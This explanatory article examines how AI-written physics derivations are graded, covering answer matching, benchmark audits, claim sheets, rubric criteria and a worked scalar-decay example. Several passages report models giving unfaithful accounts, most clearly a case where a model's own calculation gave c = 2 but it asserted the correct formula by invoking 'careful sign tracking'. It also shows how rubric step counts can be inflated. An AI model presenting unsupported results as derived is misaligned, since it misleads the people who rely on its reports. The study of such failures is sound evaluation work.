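# Grading AI-generated physics derivations when there is no reference answer

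## Why physics derivations are graded against an answer, and where that fails

A derivation in physics is a chain of steps from stated physical assumptions to a result, usually a formula or a number. The scattering of light off an electron is a standard student example. Suppose that a photon of energy E hits an electron at rest and leaves at an angle θ to its original path, and that the collision conserves energy and momentum. Some algebra then gives the angular frequency of the outgoing photon:

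ω = 1 / [ħ/E + (ħ/mc²)(1 − cos θ)]

Here m is the electron's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write derivations like this one. They also do research calculations that would take a specialist a day, and someone has to decide which of these derivations and calculations are right.

Most graders don't read the derivation and check only whether the model's final result is equivalent to a reference answer, which experts have accepted as correct in advance. Most physics benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing models) rely on this method, called answer matching. Its appeal is that it takes less work. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) points out that an expert who grades the steps must verify every one, recognise valid routes other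 than the expected one and notice subtle loopholes. A script can compare final results thousands of times without doing any of this.

The alternative is to score the reasoning with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or thresholds for each. The person or language model that applies the rubric is the judge. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) contains a typical rubric, which a language model uses to give a score from 1 to 5. A solution gets 1 if it violates physical laws, 3 if it applies mostly correct laws with minor mistakes, and 5 if it has correct units, plausible intermediate results and clear logical steps. Even this judge is given the reference answer and a worked solution. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) also gave both to their judge, which assigned letter grades from A to D. They preferred such grading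 in principle, but different judges disagreed too much with one another and with humans, so the paper's main results are based on final answers alone.

### How answer matching works

The grader must first find the final result in several pages of prose and equations. Zhu and colleagues prompt the model twice, once for a free derivation and once to copy its result into a code template, so that formatting rules do not interfere with the reasoning. Others ask for the answer in a box, but a correct answer can then lose credit for its formatting. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. One model correctly identified both vacuum states of a theory but scored zero because it left them unboxed. *PhysElite* (2026) avoids this problem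 by giving three language-model judges the whole response and having them pick out the result.

Next comes the test of equivalence, which is harder than it sounds, because one formula can take many forms. Multiply the top and bottom of the scattering formula by E/ħ and it becomes

ω = (E/ħ) / [1 + (E/mc²)(1 − cos θ)]

Equivalent answers can be written as different strings of symbols, so graders use computer algebra, commonly the Python library SymPy, to subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the difference reduces to zero, the answers match. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, strips the box and the units, standardises the notation, converts both strings into algebraic expressions, and simplifies the difference. If the conversion fails or the comparison takes more than five seconds, the answer counts as wrong, so a weakness in the software can lower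 the model's score.

The second kind of test puts numbers into both formulas and compares the outputs. Chung and colleagues ask the model for a short Python function, then run it and the expert's function on the same inputs. They illustrate this with the photon problem above. A student who wrote 1 + cos θ in place of 1 − cos θ would still get the correct value at 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero. At 60 degrees, with E, m, c and ħ all set to 1, the correct formula gives 0.67 and the wrong one 0.40. Graders therefore use several test points, but agreement at all of them still does not prove that the formulas are identical. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker of this type, in which the verdict "holds" means only numerical agreement at the sampled points.

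Symbolic and numerical checks err in opposite directions. As *ERBench* (2026) explains, a symbolic check can reject equivalent formulas if it fails to simplify them, but it does not accept different ones. A numerical check can accept different formulas that happen to agree, but it should not reject equivalent ones. In practice, it will if the tolerance is too tight. The numerical check is also much faster, averaging 0.03 seconds against 2.55 for the symbolic check.

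Neither test is much use for some kinds of result. Chung and colleagues list tensors, expressions with derivatives or integrals of fields, and the metrics that describe curved spacetimes. The spacetime around a single black hole, for example, has infinitely many correct descriptions, one for each choice of coordinates. They left such answers out of their benchmark, so it covers only physics whose answers the grader could compare.

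When the symbolic test fails or gives no verdict, many graders fall back on a language-model judge. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a majority vote among three models, while Liu and colleagues use a single model. In their results, SymPy alone passed 68% of the answers from GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, and the judge accepted the remaining 24 of 75, raising the score to 100%. The judge's task is narrow, though. The prompt in *StudyBench* (2026) states that the judge is not grading the derivation and that a matching answer is correct "even if the reasoning was imperfect".

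That instruction lets wrong derivations pass. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 model solutions to hard physics questions and located the first false step in each. Of the 154 that reached the correct answer, 24 were false passes, meaning that the check accepts them even though the derivation contains a genuine error. Liu and colleagues tested a slightly different property, whether a derivation is faithful, meaning that its steps support its final answer. Using a language-model judge, they found that 7.2% of correct answers, averaged over 39 models, lacked that support.

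One of their cases concerns the central charge, a number that characterises certain quantum field theories and here depends on a parameter λ. The model's written calculation simplifies to c = 2 for every value of λ. The model then cites "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gives −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the formula. Benchmark designers guard against this by asking for quantities that nobody would know by heart. Zhu and colleagues, for example, avoid answers such as 0, 1/2 or π and prefer long decimals or complicated expressions. That makes a remembered or guessed answer less likely, but checking the final answer still misses two mistakes that cancel.

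### When the answer key or the grader is wrong

Answer matching also fails derivations that are right. In September 2026 a group led from Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, published an audit of six widely used physics benchmarks. Physicists examined the problem, the reference answer and the model's response, and put each case into one of three categories:

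- A model error, where the problem is well posed, the reference answer is correct and the model's answer is wrong.
- A grader error, where the problem and reference are sound and the model is right, but the grading program or judge rejects its answer.
- A benchmark error, where the problem or its reference answer is itself defective, for instance because an assumption is missing or the stored result is false.

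PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on public exercises and examinations. The auditors attributed 148 of 152 cases on these benchmarks to benchmark or grader errors, and four to the model. Experts wrote the questions for the other three benchmarks: HLE-Physics (the physics part of the broad test Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark in condensed matter theory, and Zhu and colleagues' CritPt. The table gives the attributions and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after correction.

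| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
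| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Accuracy is an average over four attempts per question, except for the first CritPt figure, which averages five.

The clearest grader error comes from PHYBench, which gave a score of zero to an answer equal to the reference. In the problem, three identical balls sit touching on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The model answered T = P/(3√6), and the reference answer is T = (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second. PHYBench scores answers by edit distance, which measures how much one expression must change to become the other.

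The benchmark errors are more varied. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ, and its stored answer is −√2. The author set up the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line; the correct value is 2 − √2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative either, so checking the sign would have exposed the mistake without a reference answer. A CritPt question asked for the ground-state energy of a magnetic model without saying which of two common spin conventions it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and a solver cannot tell which one the author intended.

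The corrected scores are hard to compare with the original ones because they come from different sets of questions. On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues discarded the defective questions and scored the models on the rest. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired questions where they could, which required judging what the question writer meant. Discarding questions may explain the whole rise on HLE-Physics. An accuracy of 47.3% on the original 202 questions means about 96 correct answers, which would be about 82% of the 116 remaining questions, above the corrected score. This assumes the model got almost none of the discarded questions right, which is likely because it had failed all of them in the run used to select questions for the audit. The same calculation for PHYBench gives only about 30%, and the jump to 90.2% there comes from replacing the grader.

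CritPt is the most disputed case. Zhu and colleagues built its grading scripts with great care because they distrusted language-model judges. They keep the reference answers private, so Ansari and colleagues had to derive their own to audit the benchmark, and they then graded with a language-model judge. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording of 56 challenges, compared with the published 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from the grading, which fits what they saw on PHYBench. But the official evaluation releases only total scores, so they could not see which answers the scripts had rejected, and wrong answers in the private key could produce the same gap.

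The audit measures how often answer matching rejects good work, but not how often it accepts bad work. On the four benchmarks where the auditors could see individual verdicts, they reviewed the 250 questions that the grader had rejected and none of the 252 that it had accepted. Their labels are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers examined the same question, they chose the same category 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, though. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault on only 22 of the 196 questions that two of them examined.

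Yeadon and colleagues independently examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in detail and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical. Their rate is lower than the Yale group's 86 in 202, as expected, because the Yale count also includes ambiguous and underspecified questions. Even a 16% error rate is a serious problem for a test on which the best models differ by a few points.

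### Unpublished problems and open ones

One response is to collect better answers. In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues released 50 research-level problems in *TheoPhysEval* whose answers, to their knowledge, nobody had published. Each would typically take a world expert about a day. Many are variations on a recent paper. One requires redoing a calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions and solving the resulting equations numerically, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 with web search and code execution, at an average of under three dollars per problem. Without web search, it solved 46. Each figure comes from a single run.

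Astra's initial score was lower, at nearly 90%, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The organisers gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. The experts rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, and in every one of these cases Astra's original answer proved right. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted writing one of the faulty solutions. The one problem left unsolved asks for a differential equation that reproduces a given curve, and its wording is something of a trick.

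Even specialists who had solved a problem specifically to test AI sometimes supplied a wrong answer key. These errors were found because the model's answers differed from the keys. If there had been a shared error, one made in both the derivation and the check, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some contributors used AI tools to prepare their solutions, which makes shared errors somewhat more likely.

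Chandra and colleagues accepted only problems with solutions that were easy to verify and hard to guess, and they turned formulas into numbers because physicists write the same expression in many forms and with different symbols. A language model could translate between them, but Chandra and colleagues regarded it as another source of error. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a material. The final version fixes every physical constant and asks for the rate at two axion masses. A script can then check the two numbers, but this tests the formula only at those masses. Using numbers also did not remove all ambiguity. After the final runs, the organisers found two problems with incompletely specified conventions and had to allow more than one answer.

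Grading against an answer leaves the derivation itself ungraded, along with most of the work that comes before a calculation. Chandra and colleagues describe physics research as building a theory, choosing a good question about it, and turning that question into something one can calculate. A checkable answer exists only after that last step. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when the first proves too hard, and the agents' taste in problems differs from a physicist's. They offer these as impressions and have no measurements to support them.

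Answer matching is impossible for open problems because there is no earlier result to compare with the first proposed one. Suvrat Raju, who coordinated TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans that it would have no second version because contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could. Raju said one can go on asking models about open research, "but that's not an evaluation". Ansari and colleagues ran AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. They report that the agents fully solved none of the problems and made less progress than similar agents have made in mathematics.

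## Stating exactly what the derivation claims

Before reading a derivation, a grader with no reference answer should write down what it is supposed to establish. This short record, called a claim sheet, has six entries: the target quantity, the assumptions, the range of validity, the order of approximation, the conventions, and the parts a complete solution must contain.

When there is a reference answer, some definitions can safely be left unstated. If a sound solution uses an unexpected convention, its result disagrees with the reference, and whoever investigates the disagreement finds the gap in the question. An open problem has no reference answer, so this check is unavailable. If a formula looks four times too large, the solver may have made a mistake or defined a constant differently. The grader can tell which only if the definitions were settled beforehand.

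### How benchmark writers remove ambiguity

Many of the exercises that Liu and colleagues adapted for QFT-Bench, their quantum field theory benchmark, relied on assumptions or notation from elsewhere in a textbook chapter, or did not make clear which quantity the student should find. The team rewrote these as self-contained problems, ran Anthropic's Sonnet-5 on the whole set and read its responses by hand. This exposed more missing assumptions, undefined symbols and unstated conventions, which they fixed one by one.

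One of these problems comes from Seiberg–Witten theory, which describes a quantum field theory that physicists can partly solve exactly. Two functions of a complex number u, written a and a_D, determine the masses of certain particles. When u travels once counterclockwise around a particular special point, a_D comes back unchanged but a becomes a − 2a_D. The problem asks for the matrix that describes this change. With the functions in the order (a_D, a), the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A clockwise trip changes the −2 to 2, and listing the functions in the opposite order moves that entry to the upper right corner. The same physics can therefore give four different matrices, so the final wording specifies both the direction and the order. Liu and colleagues also fixed the path that u takes, because the matrix at another special point can depend on which side of the first point the path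 goes.

Another problem concerns a free fermion field, which physicists write as a sum of elementary vibrations called oscillators. Doubling every oscillator and halving every coefficient leaves the field unchanged, so a question about the coefficients has no definite answer until someone fixes the normalisation. Liu and colleagues stated the normalisation and a rule for ordering products of fields, since swapping two fermion fields changes the sign of the product. They also had to state the sector, which determines whether the field returns with the same sign or the opposite one after going around a closed loop. The sector is a physical assumption rather than a convention, because the two sectors have different energy levels and no conversion factor turns one set into the other.

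A solver may depart from a convention even when the problem states it clearly. One QFT-Bench problem asks for the conserved charge that belongs to a specified transformation. Moonshot's model Kimi-K3 derived the correct expression, then multiplied it by e, the unit of charge, so that its first term would equal the usual electric charge. The transformation had already fixed the normalisation, so the final answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues had a language model classify all the failures. It attributed 23% of failures in the higher-scoring half of the models, and 13% in the other half, to a familiar result or definition displacing the one in the problem or the model's own. A grader without an answer key could easily prefer Kimi-K3's formula because it looks like the one in the textbooks.

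### A worked example: one particle decays into two

The decay of a heavy particle into two lighter ones is a useful test case because the calculation is short and physicists know the answer. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) took the problem from Peskin and Schroeder's standard textbook and gave it to two DeepSeek models of different sizes. A separate copy of the larger model, which could see the solution, commented on each attempt. The larger model reached a passing solution in 91% of 300 runs and the smaller one in 54%.

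The theory has two kinds of scalar particle, meaning particles without spin: a heavy one, Φ, with mass M, and a light one, φ, with mass m. Its Lagrangian, the expression from which physicists derive the behaviour of the fields, is

L = ½(∂Φ)² − ½M²Φ² + ½(∂φ)² − ½m²φ² − μΦφφ

The first four terms describe particles that move freely. The last term allows a Φ to turn into two φ, with a strength set by the coupling μ. The task is to find the lifetime of the Φ to lowest order in μ, assuming M is greater than 2m. The lifetime is 1/Γ, where Γ is the decay rate, the probability of decay per unit time.

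The calculation starts with the vertex factor, the number that the interaction contributes where the three particles meet. Either φ field in the interaction can produce either outgoing particle, which gives two equal contributions and a vertex factor of −2iμ. The amplitude, whose squared magnitude determines the probability of the decay, is therefore 𝓜 = −2μ, and |𝓜|² = 4μ².

Next come the momenta. In the rest frame of the Φ, each product carries half the energy, M/2. Its momentum is

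p = √(M²/4 − m²) = Mβ/2, with β = √(1 − 4m²/M²)

The quantity β is also the speed of each product as a fraction of the speed of light.

The remaining ingredient is the phase space, which counts the final states available to the products. Jackson (2000), in *Kinematics*, a reference article for particle physicists, gives the decay rate into a small range of directions dΩ:

dΓ = |𝓜|² p dΩ / (32π²M²)

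Adding up all directions would give 4π. But the two φ are identical, so a decay that sends one to the left and the other to the right is the same final state as the reverse. Counting each state once leaves 2π, which is the factor of 1/2 for identical particles. The result is

Γ = 4μ² × (Mβ/2) / (32π²M²) × 2π = μ²β/(8πM)

In a decay into two identical particles, the vertex factor contains a 2 and the phase space a 1/2. The rate contains the square of the vertex factor, so it is 4/2 = 2 times the rate for two distinguishable products. A course solution from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) shows the same effect for three identical particles. The amplitude gains a factor of 6 and the phase space a factor of 1/6, so the rate is 36/6 = 6 times the rate for three distinguishable products.

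For M = 1, m = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, β is exactly 0.8. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the decay rate is about 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ and the lifetime is 1000π, or about 3142. If the unit of mass is 1 GeV, roughly the mass of a proton, the lifetime is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds.

### The same decay under other definitions

UT Austin's *Solutions for problem set #9* treats the same decay but writes the interaction as −(μ/2)Φφφ. The extra 1/2 cancels the 2 in the vertex factor, and the rate becomes μ²β/(32πM), a quarter of the result above. Both results are correct, because μ stands for a different quantity in each.

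Other versions of the problem differ in more than the coupling. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 12* (2023), φ is the heavy particle, the light one is χ, and the interaction is +½gφχ². The terms with derivatives also have the opposite sign to those above, because the course uses the other common sign convention for distances in spacetime. None of these signs affects the rate at lowest order, which depends on g², but the 1/2 does. A research paper on dark matter, *Scotogenic dark matter from gauged Lμ+Lτ* (2026), gives a general formula that also covers decays into two different particles. For products of equal mass it reduces to

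Γ = g²β / (16πM(1 + δ))

where δ is 1 if the products are identical and 0 if they are not. This formula, too, assumes a coupling with a 1/2 in front. To apply it to −μΦφφ one has to set g = 2μ, and anyone who sets g = μ gets a quarter of the correct rate.

A grader who reads the solution first and looks up its final result, μ²β/(32πM), will find respectable sources that seem to confirm it, but the result is wrong by a factor of four for the interaction −μΦφφ. Writing down the coupling before reading the solution removes the temptation to choose whichever convention makes the answer right.

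The target quantity has to be stated just as carefully. Jackson defines the lifetime as the mean lifetime of a particle at rest. A moving particle lives longer by a factor of E/M, the ratio of its energy to its mass, and a half-life is 0.69 times the mean lifetime. Liu and colleagues instruct their judge to reject any quantity other than the one requested, even if the conversion is easy, as it is when a model gives m² instead of m. A grader of open problems may be more lenient about easy conversions, but first has to know which quantity the solver has given.

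Some assumptions are easy to miss because textbooks leave them out. *Problem Set 11*, from the University of British Columbia, uses the same interaction and warns students that its potential energy has no lower bound. If Φ is large and negative, increasing φ lowers the energy without limit, so strictly speaking the theory has no stable vacuum in which a particle could decay. The problem set tells students not to worry, because further terms could fix this without affecting physics at low energies. The textbook wording that Niarchos and colleagues reproduce does not mention the issue. A solution that declared the lifetime undefined would be unhelpful, but to explain why, a grader would need to assume that such terms exist.

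UBC also asks whether the Φ could decay into three φ if M were greater than 3m. It couldn't, because every interaction involves the φ in pairs. The answer affects the target because a lifetime depends on the total rate of all possible decays. Decay into four φ would require M to exceed 4m, which is 1.2 in the numerical example, so at M = 1 the Φ can only decay into two.

### Four faulty versions

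Small changes to the correct derivation produce four faulty ones, some easier for a grader to catch than others. The last column uses M = 1, m = 0.3 and μ = 0.1.

| Version | Fault | Final formula for Γ | Value of Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | μ²β/(8πM) | 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | Omits the 1/2 for identical particles | μ²β/(4πM) | 6.37 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | Has M² in the denominator | μ²β/(8πM²) | 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ |
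| 3 | Has m² in place of 4m² | μ²√(1 − m²/M²)/(8πM) | 3.80 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | Starts from a wrong vertex factor and inserts the missing 4 by assertion | μ²β/(8πM) | 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ |

In Version 1 the solver integrates over all directions and counts every final state twice. Version 2 arises if the solver writes the momentum as β/2 instead of Mβ/2. Its numerical value is right only because M = 1. In Version 3 the solver factors M²/4 out of M²/4 − m² incorrectly, writing 1 − m²/M² instead of 1 − 4m²/M².

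Version 4 ends with the correct formula. The solver takes the vertex factor to be −iμ, obtains μ²β/(32πM), and then writes that "restoring the standard combinatorial factor" gives μ²β/(8πM). No step justifies this factor of 4. Answer matching would pass the derivation, but it is not faithful, because Liu and colleagues' instructions for judging faithfulness list changing a factor by bare assertion to match a known result as unfaithful. On an open problem, a solver with the same wrong vertex factor would have no known result to match and would probably stop at μ²β/(32πM).

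### The claim sheet

The list of required parts helps the grader decide which mistakes matter. For example, UT Austin's solution swaps the two masses when it lists the propagators, the factors for particles that exist only between two interactions. The lowest-order decay has a single interaction and no such particles, so the mistake cannot affect the result. The grader also needs the list to measure completeness, which Niarchos and colleagues score as the number of requirements a solution addresses divided by the total number.

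The completed sheet for the scalar decay is below. It does not contain the answer, so a grader could write a sheet for an open problem in the same way.

| Entry | Scalar decay |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Mean lifetime τ = 1/Γ of a single Φ at rest, as a formula in μ, M and m |
| Assumptions | Φ and φ are real scalar fields in empty space; −μΦφφ is the only interaction that affects the decay; other terms keep the energy bounded below |
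| Range of validity | M > 2m, and μ small compared with the masses |
| Order of approximation | Lowest order, so Γ is proportional to μ²; corrections begin at μ⁴ |
| Conventions | ħ = c = 1; no 1/2 in front of the coupling; the solver may choose the sign convention for spacetime distances |
| Required parts | Vertex factor and amplitude; momentum of the products; phase space; factor for identical particles; final formulas for Γ and τ |

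## Scoring the reasoning: which criteria work without an answer

Once the claim sheet is complete, the grader can, for example, score the derivation on process criteria, which apply to the reasoning rather than to whether the result matches a reference answer. SCALAR, the system Niarchos and colleagues used for the scalar decay problem, has five such criteria in its rubric: rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency. Each is worth 10 points, and correctness is worth another 50.

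### The SCALAR study and its rubric

SCALAR consists of three language models. The actor writes a solution, the critic comments on it, and the actor tries again, for up to four or five attempts. The judge scores every attempt but takes no part in the exchange. Niarchos and colleagues tested three actors on three textbook problems, with 900 runs per actor. The first problem is the decay. The second concerns the correlation between a field's values at two points that no light signal could connect, and the third is about how certain operators in string theory change under rescaling.

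Revision raised the larger DeepSeek model's average score from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last. Telling it that it was an expert made no measurable difference, and harsh criticism was never reliably better than mild. These results are weak evidence about open problems, though, because both the judge and the critic saw the reference solution. The critic had instructions not to reveal it, but could still steer the actor towards it.

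The rubric defines a measure for each criterion:

| Criterion | Points | Measure | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50 | Error density: errors ÷ steps | No errors, and a result within 1% of the expected one |
| Rigour | 10 | Justification ratio: justified statements ÷ all statements | A ratio of 1 |
| Logical flow | 10 | Dependency graph: which steps rest on which | Every step follows from earlier ones, without circularity |
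| Justification | 10 | Average number of explanation steps per result | At least 3 |
| Completeness | 10 | Coverage: requirements addressed ÷ all requirements | A ratio of 1 |
| Physical consistency | 10 | Dimensions, units and limiting cases | Consistent dimensions, correct limits and a plausible result |

For rigour and completeness, lower ratios earn fewer points. A ratio of at least 0.8 gives 7 to 9 points, and a ratio below 0.5 gives at most 3. For correctness, an error density below 0.1 gives 42 to 49 points, a density from 0.1 up to 0.3 gives 27 to 41, and anything higher gives at most 26. Niarchos and colleagues describe these thresholds as working conventions chosen to make the grading reproducible.

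An attempt passes if its final result is equivalent to the reference answer, its total score is at least 80, and its correctness score is at least 40. An attempt with all 50 correctness points therefore needs only 30 of the 50 process points.

Dividing errors by steps lets a solver gain points by splitting a line of algebra in two, even though the physics stays the same. One error in ten steps limits correctness to 41 points, while one error in eleven guarantees at least 42. The passing minimum of 40 also falls inside the band for error densities between 0.1 and 0.3, so a derivation with errors in a fifth of its steps can pass, provided its final formula matches.

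### What would remain without a reference

In an appendix, Niarchos and colleagues consider how the rubric would work on an open problem. Correctness and the pass rule would lose their present meaning, because both involve a comparison with the known result. The judge's accuracy score for the critic would also lose its meaning. That score combines precision, the share of the critic's objections that are sound, with recall, the share of the real errors it finds. Suppose a solution contains eight errors and the critic raises five objections, four of them sound. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, but nobody can calculate either without a list of the real errors.

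They would replace the match to a reference answer with outside evidence, such as limiting cases, simulations, experiments, theorem prover output or expert review. Correctness would then measure how many of these constraints the result satisfies. They argue that the five process criteria "remain meaningful without a reference solution".

The study did not test this proposal. Every judge saw the reference solution. Niarchos and colleagues had other models re-score the stored attempts, sometimes with very different results, but they kept the same prompt. A judge that can see the final formula is wrong may also mark down the reasoning that led to it. The study's process scores could therefore look more informative than they would be on an open problem. A direct test would re-score the stored attempts with the solution hidden and compare the two sets of process scores.

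"Meaningful" implies only that a judge could apply the criteria, not that a high score would make the result more likely to be right. That depends on what each criterion measures, whether a judge can measure it without knowing the correct answer, and whether a wrong derivation can get full marks.

### The process criteria one by one

**Rigour.** The justification ratio depends on what the judge accepts as a justification. Suppose the solver in Version 1 of the decay justifies integrating over all directions by saying that a particle can leave in any direction. A lenient judge, who accepts any relevant reason, can count this step as justified without knowing the answer. A strict judge, who accepts only valid reasons, has to notice that the integral counts every final state twice, which is the mistake that makes the result wrong.

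The rubric does not specify which of these readings applies. Under the lenient one, a wrong derivation can easily get 10 out of 10. The strict one prevents this, but requires the judge to find errors unaided, which is also the hard part of scoring correctness. Scoring either rigour in this strict sense or correctness requires a judge who knows enough physics to recognise a false step, but does not strictly require a stored answer. The boundary between the two is therefore less sharp than the proposal suggests.

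SCALAR's judge also fills in 20 diagnostic flags, including one for missing symmetry or counting factors. A flag this specific may help a judge notice the error in Version 1, where a general request to assess rigour would not.

To score **logical flow**, the judge works out how the steps depend on one another, which requires no reference answer. This can reveal that a solver assumed the result in order to prove it, or introduced a formula without justification. But a false starting point goes undetected if the rest of the derivation is consistent with it. For example, if the solver begins with the wrong vertex factor and calculates correctly from there, every later step still follows from the earlier ones.

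**Justification.** This is the easiest criterion to satisfy without improving the physics, because a model can just write more. Averaging can also hide an unexplained result. If nine results have four explanation steps each and a tenth has none, the average is 3.6, which is enough for full marks. In the SCALAR runs, justification was the most persistent weakness among the six criteria, so the models did not inflate their scores this way by default. Still, requiring three explanation steps per result is largely a matter of style. A specialist would give no explanation for a routine integral and a full page for a doubtful approximation.

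**Completeness.** The claim sheet makes this criterion more useful because it lists the required parts, so the judge can check for them without knowing the answer. The claim sheet for the decay lists five, including the factor for identical particles. If Version 1 omits that factor without comment, it addresses four of the five and gets 7 to 9 points.

Coverage measures whether a solution addresses each requirement, even if it does so incorrectly. Suppose the solver adds: "The 2 in the vertex factor already accounts for the identical particles, so no further factor is needed." The sentence is false, but it addresses the fifth requirement and raises the score to 10. On an open problem, the list itself may also be incomplete, and the solver could well have overlooked the same requirement.

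Unlike the other four criteria, **physical consistency** mostly concerns the final result rather than the reasoning. A grader could check the dimensions and limits of the final formula without reading the derivation. These are external checks, meaning their outcome does not depend on the judge's opinion of the text. Only the last part of the criterion, whether the result is physically plausible, requires the judge's opinion.

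Adding this criterion's score to the others also weakens the criterion. A dimensionally inconsistent result gets at most 3 of 10 points here, but its total can still reach 43 of 50 if the other four scores are perfect. Version 2 of the decay, which has M² in the denominator where M should be, could score that high. Yet its dimensions alone prove it wrong, however clearly it is explained. It would be better to leave dimensions and limits out of the total and reject any result that fails this criterion.

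### Two flawed derivations on the same rubric

The process total depends little on the answer, as Versions 1 and 4 of the decay derivation show. Version 1's answer is wrong by a factor of 2, while Version 4 reaches the right formula only by using an unexplained factor of 4 to compensate for a wrong vertex factor.

Suppose that each derivation has ten steps, that Version 1 includes the false sentence about identical particles, and that the judge is lenient about reasons. The rubric then gives these scores:

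| Criterion | Version 1: wrong formula | Version 4: right formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 10 | 7–9 |
| Logical flow | 10 | 7–9 |
| Justification | 10 | 10 |
| Completeness | 10 | 10 |
| Physical consistency | 10 | 10 |
| **Process total** | **50** | **44–48** |

Version 1 gets full marks for physical consistency because an extra factor of 2 changes neither the dimensions nor the points at which the rate vanishes. Version 4 loses points because one of its ten statements has no justification and does not follow from the previous step. It still gets full marks for justification if the other nine statements are explained well enough to keep the average high.

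This ranking makes some sense, since the unexplained factor of 4 is worse reasoning than a plausible counting mistake. But both derivations contain errors and still score close to the maximum. A grader who accepted anything above 40 would record two false passes.

With the reference answer restored, Version 1 fails the full rubric only because its formula does not match that answer. One error in ten steps allows up to 41 points for correctness, so the total can reach 91, and the derivation meets both numerical thresholds.

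Version 4 can pass even with the reference. If the judge does not count the steps that inherit the vertex factor error, the derivation has two errors, the vertex factor and the unexplained correction. An error density of 0.2 allows up to 41 points for correctness. With 40 or 41, the total is between 84 and 89, and the formula matches. If the solver spread the same algebra over 21 steps, the density would drop below 0.1, and the derivation would be certain to pass.

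### Scores that compare the steps with a reference solution

Other schemes score the steps by comparing them with those of a known solution. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns the reference solution into a graph. Each node is a formula, and arrows lead from each formula to those that depend on it. A program extracts the formulas from the model's solution and looks for equivalents in the graph. To compare two equations, it assigns random values to all variables but one, solves for the remaining one and repeats the test several times.

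The model gets credit for every formula that matches and every formula that a matched one depends on. The score is the credited share of the graph, so a model loses nothing by leaving out an obvious intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that credits all matched formulas and their prerequisites and nothing else. The proof assumes that a model that reaches a formula deserves credit for its prerequisites.

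Version 4 violates that assumption. Suppose the graph for the decay has five nodes: the amplitude, the momentum, the phase-space formula, the decay rate and the lifetime. Version 1 gets the first three right and scores 60%. Version 4 matches the lifetime, which depends on everything else, so it scores 100% and gets credit for an amplitude it calculated incorrectly. Whenever a problem has a single final answer, matching it earns full marks, because every formula in the graph must lead to it. The method therefore gives partial credit to wrong answers but gives sound and flawed derivations of the right answer the same score.

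OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, got 29% of the final answers right but scored 54% with partial credit for its steps. To see whether the step scores matched expert opinion, Zhao and colleagues had two physicists grade solutions to 70 problems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank all solutions in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The graph method reached 0.35 and a language-model judge 0.29. Both show weak agreement, though the judge was at a disadvantage because it could only give 0 or 1. The Yale group's audit also found that the matching is not very reliable.

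Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, compare meanings instead of formulas. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write questions and solutions from physics papers and extract the key reasoning steps, each with a weight for its importance. A second program converts these steps, and every sentence of the solution under test, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates three scores:

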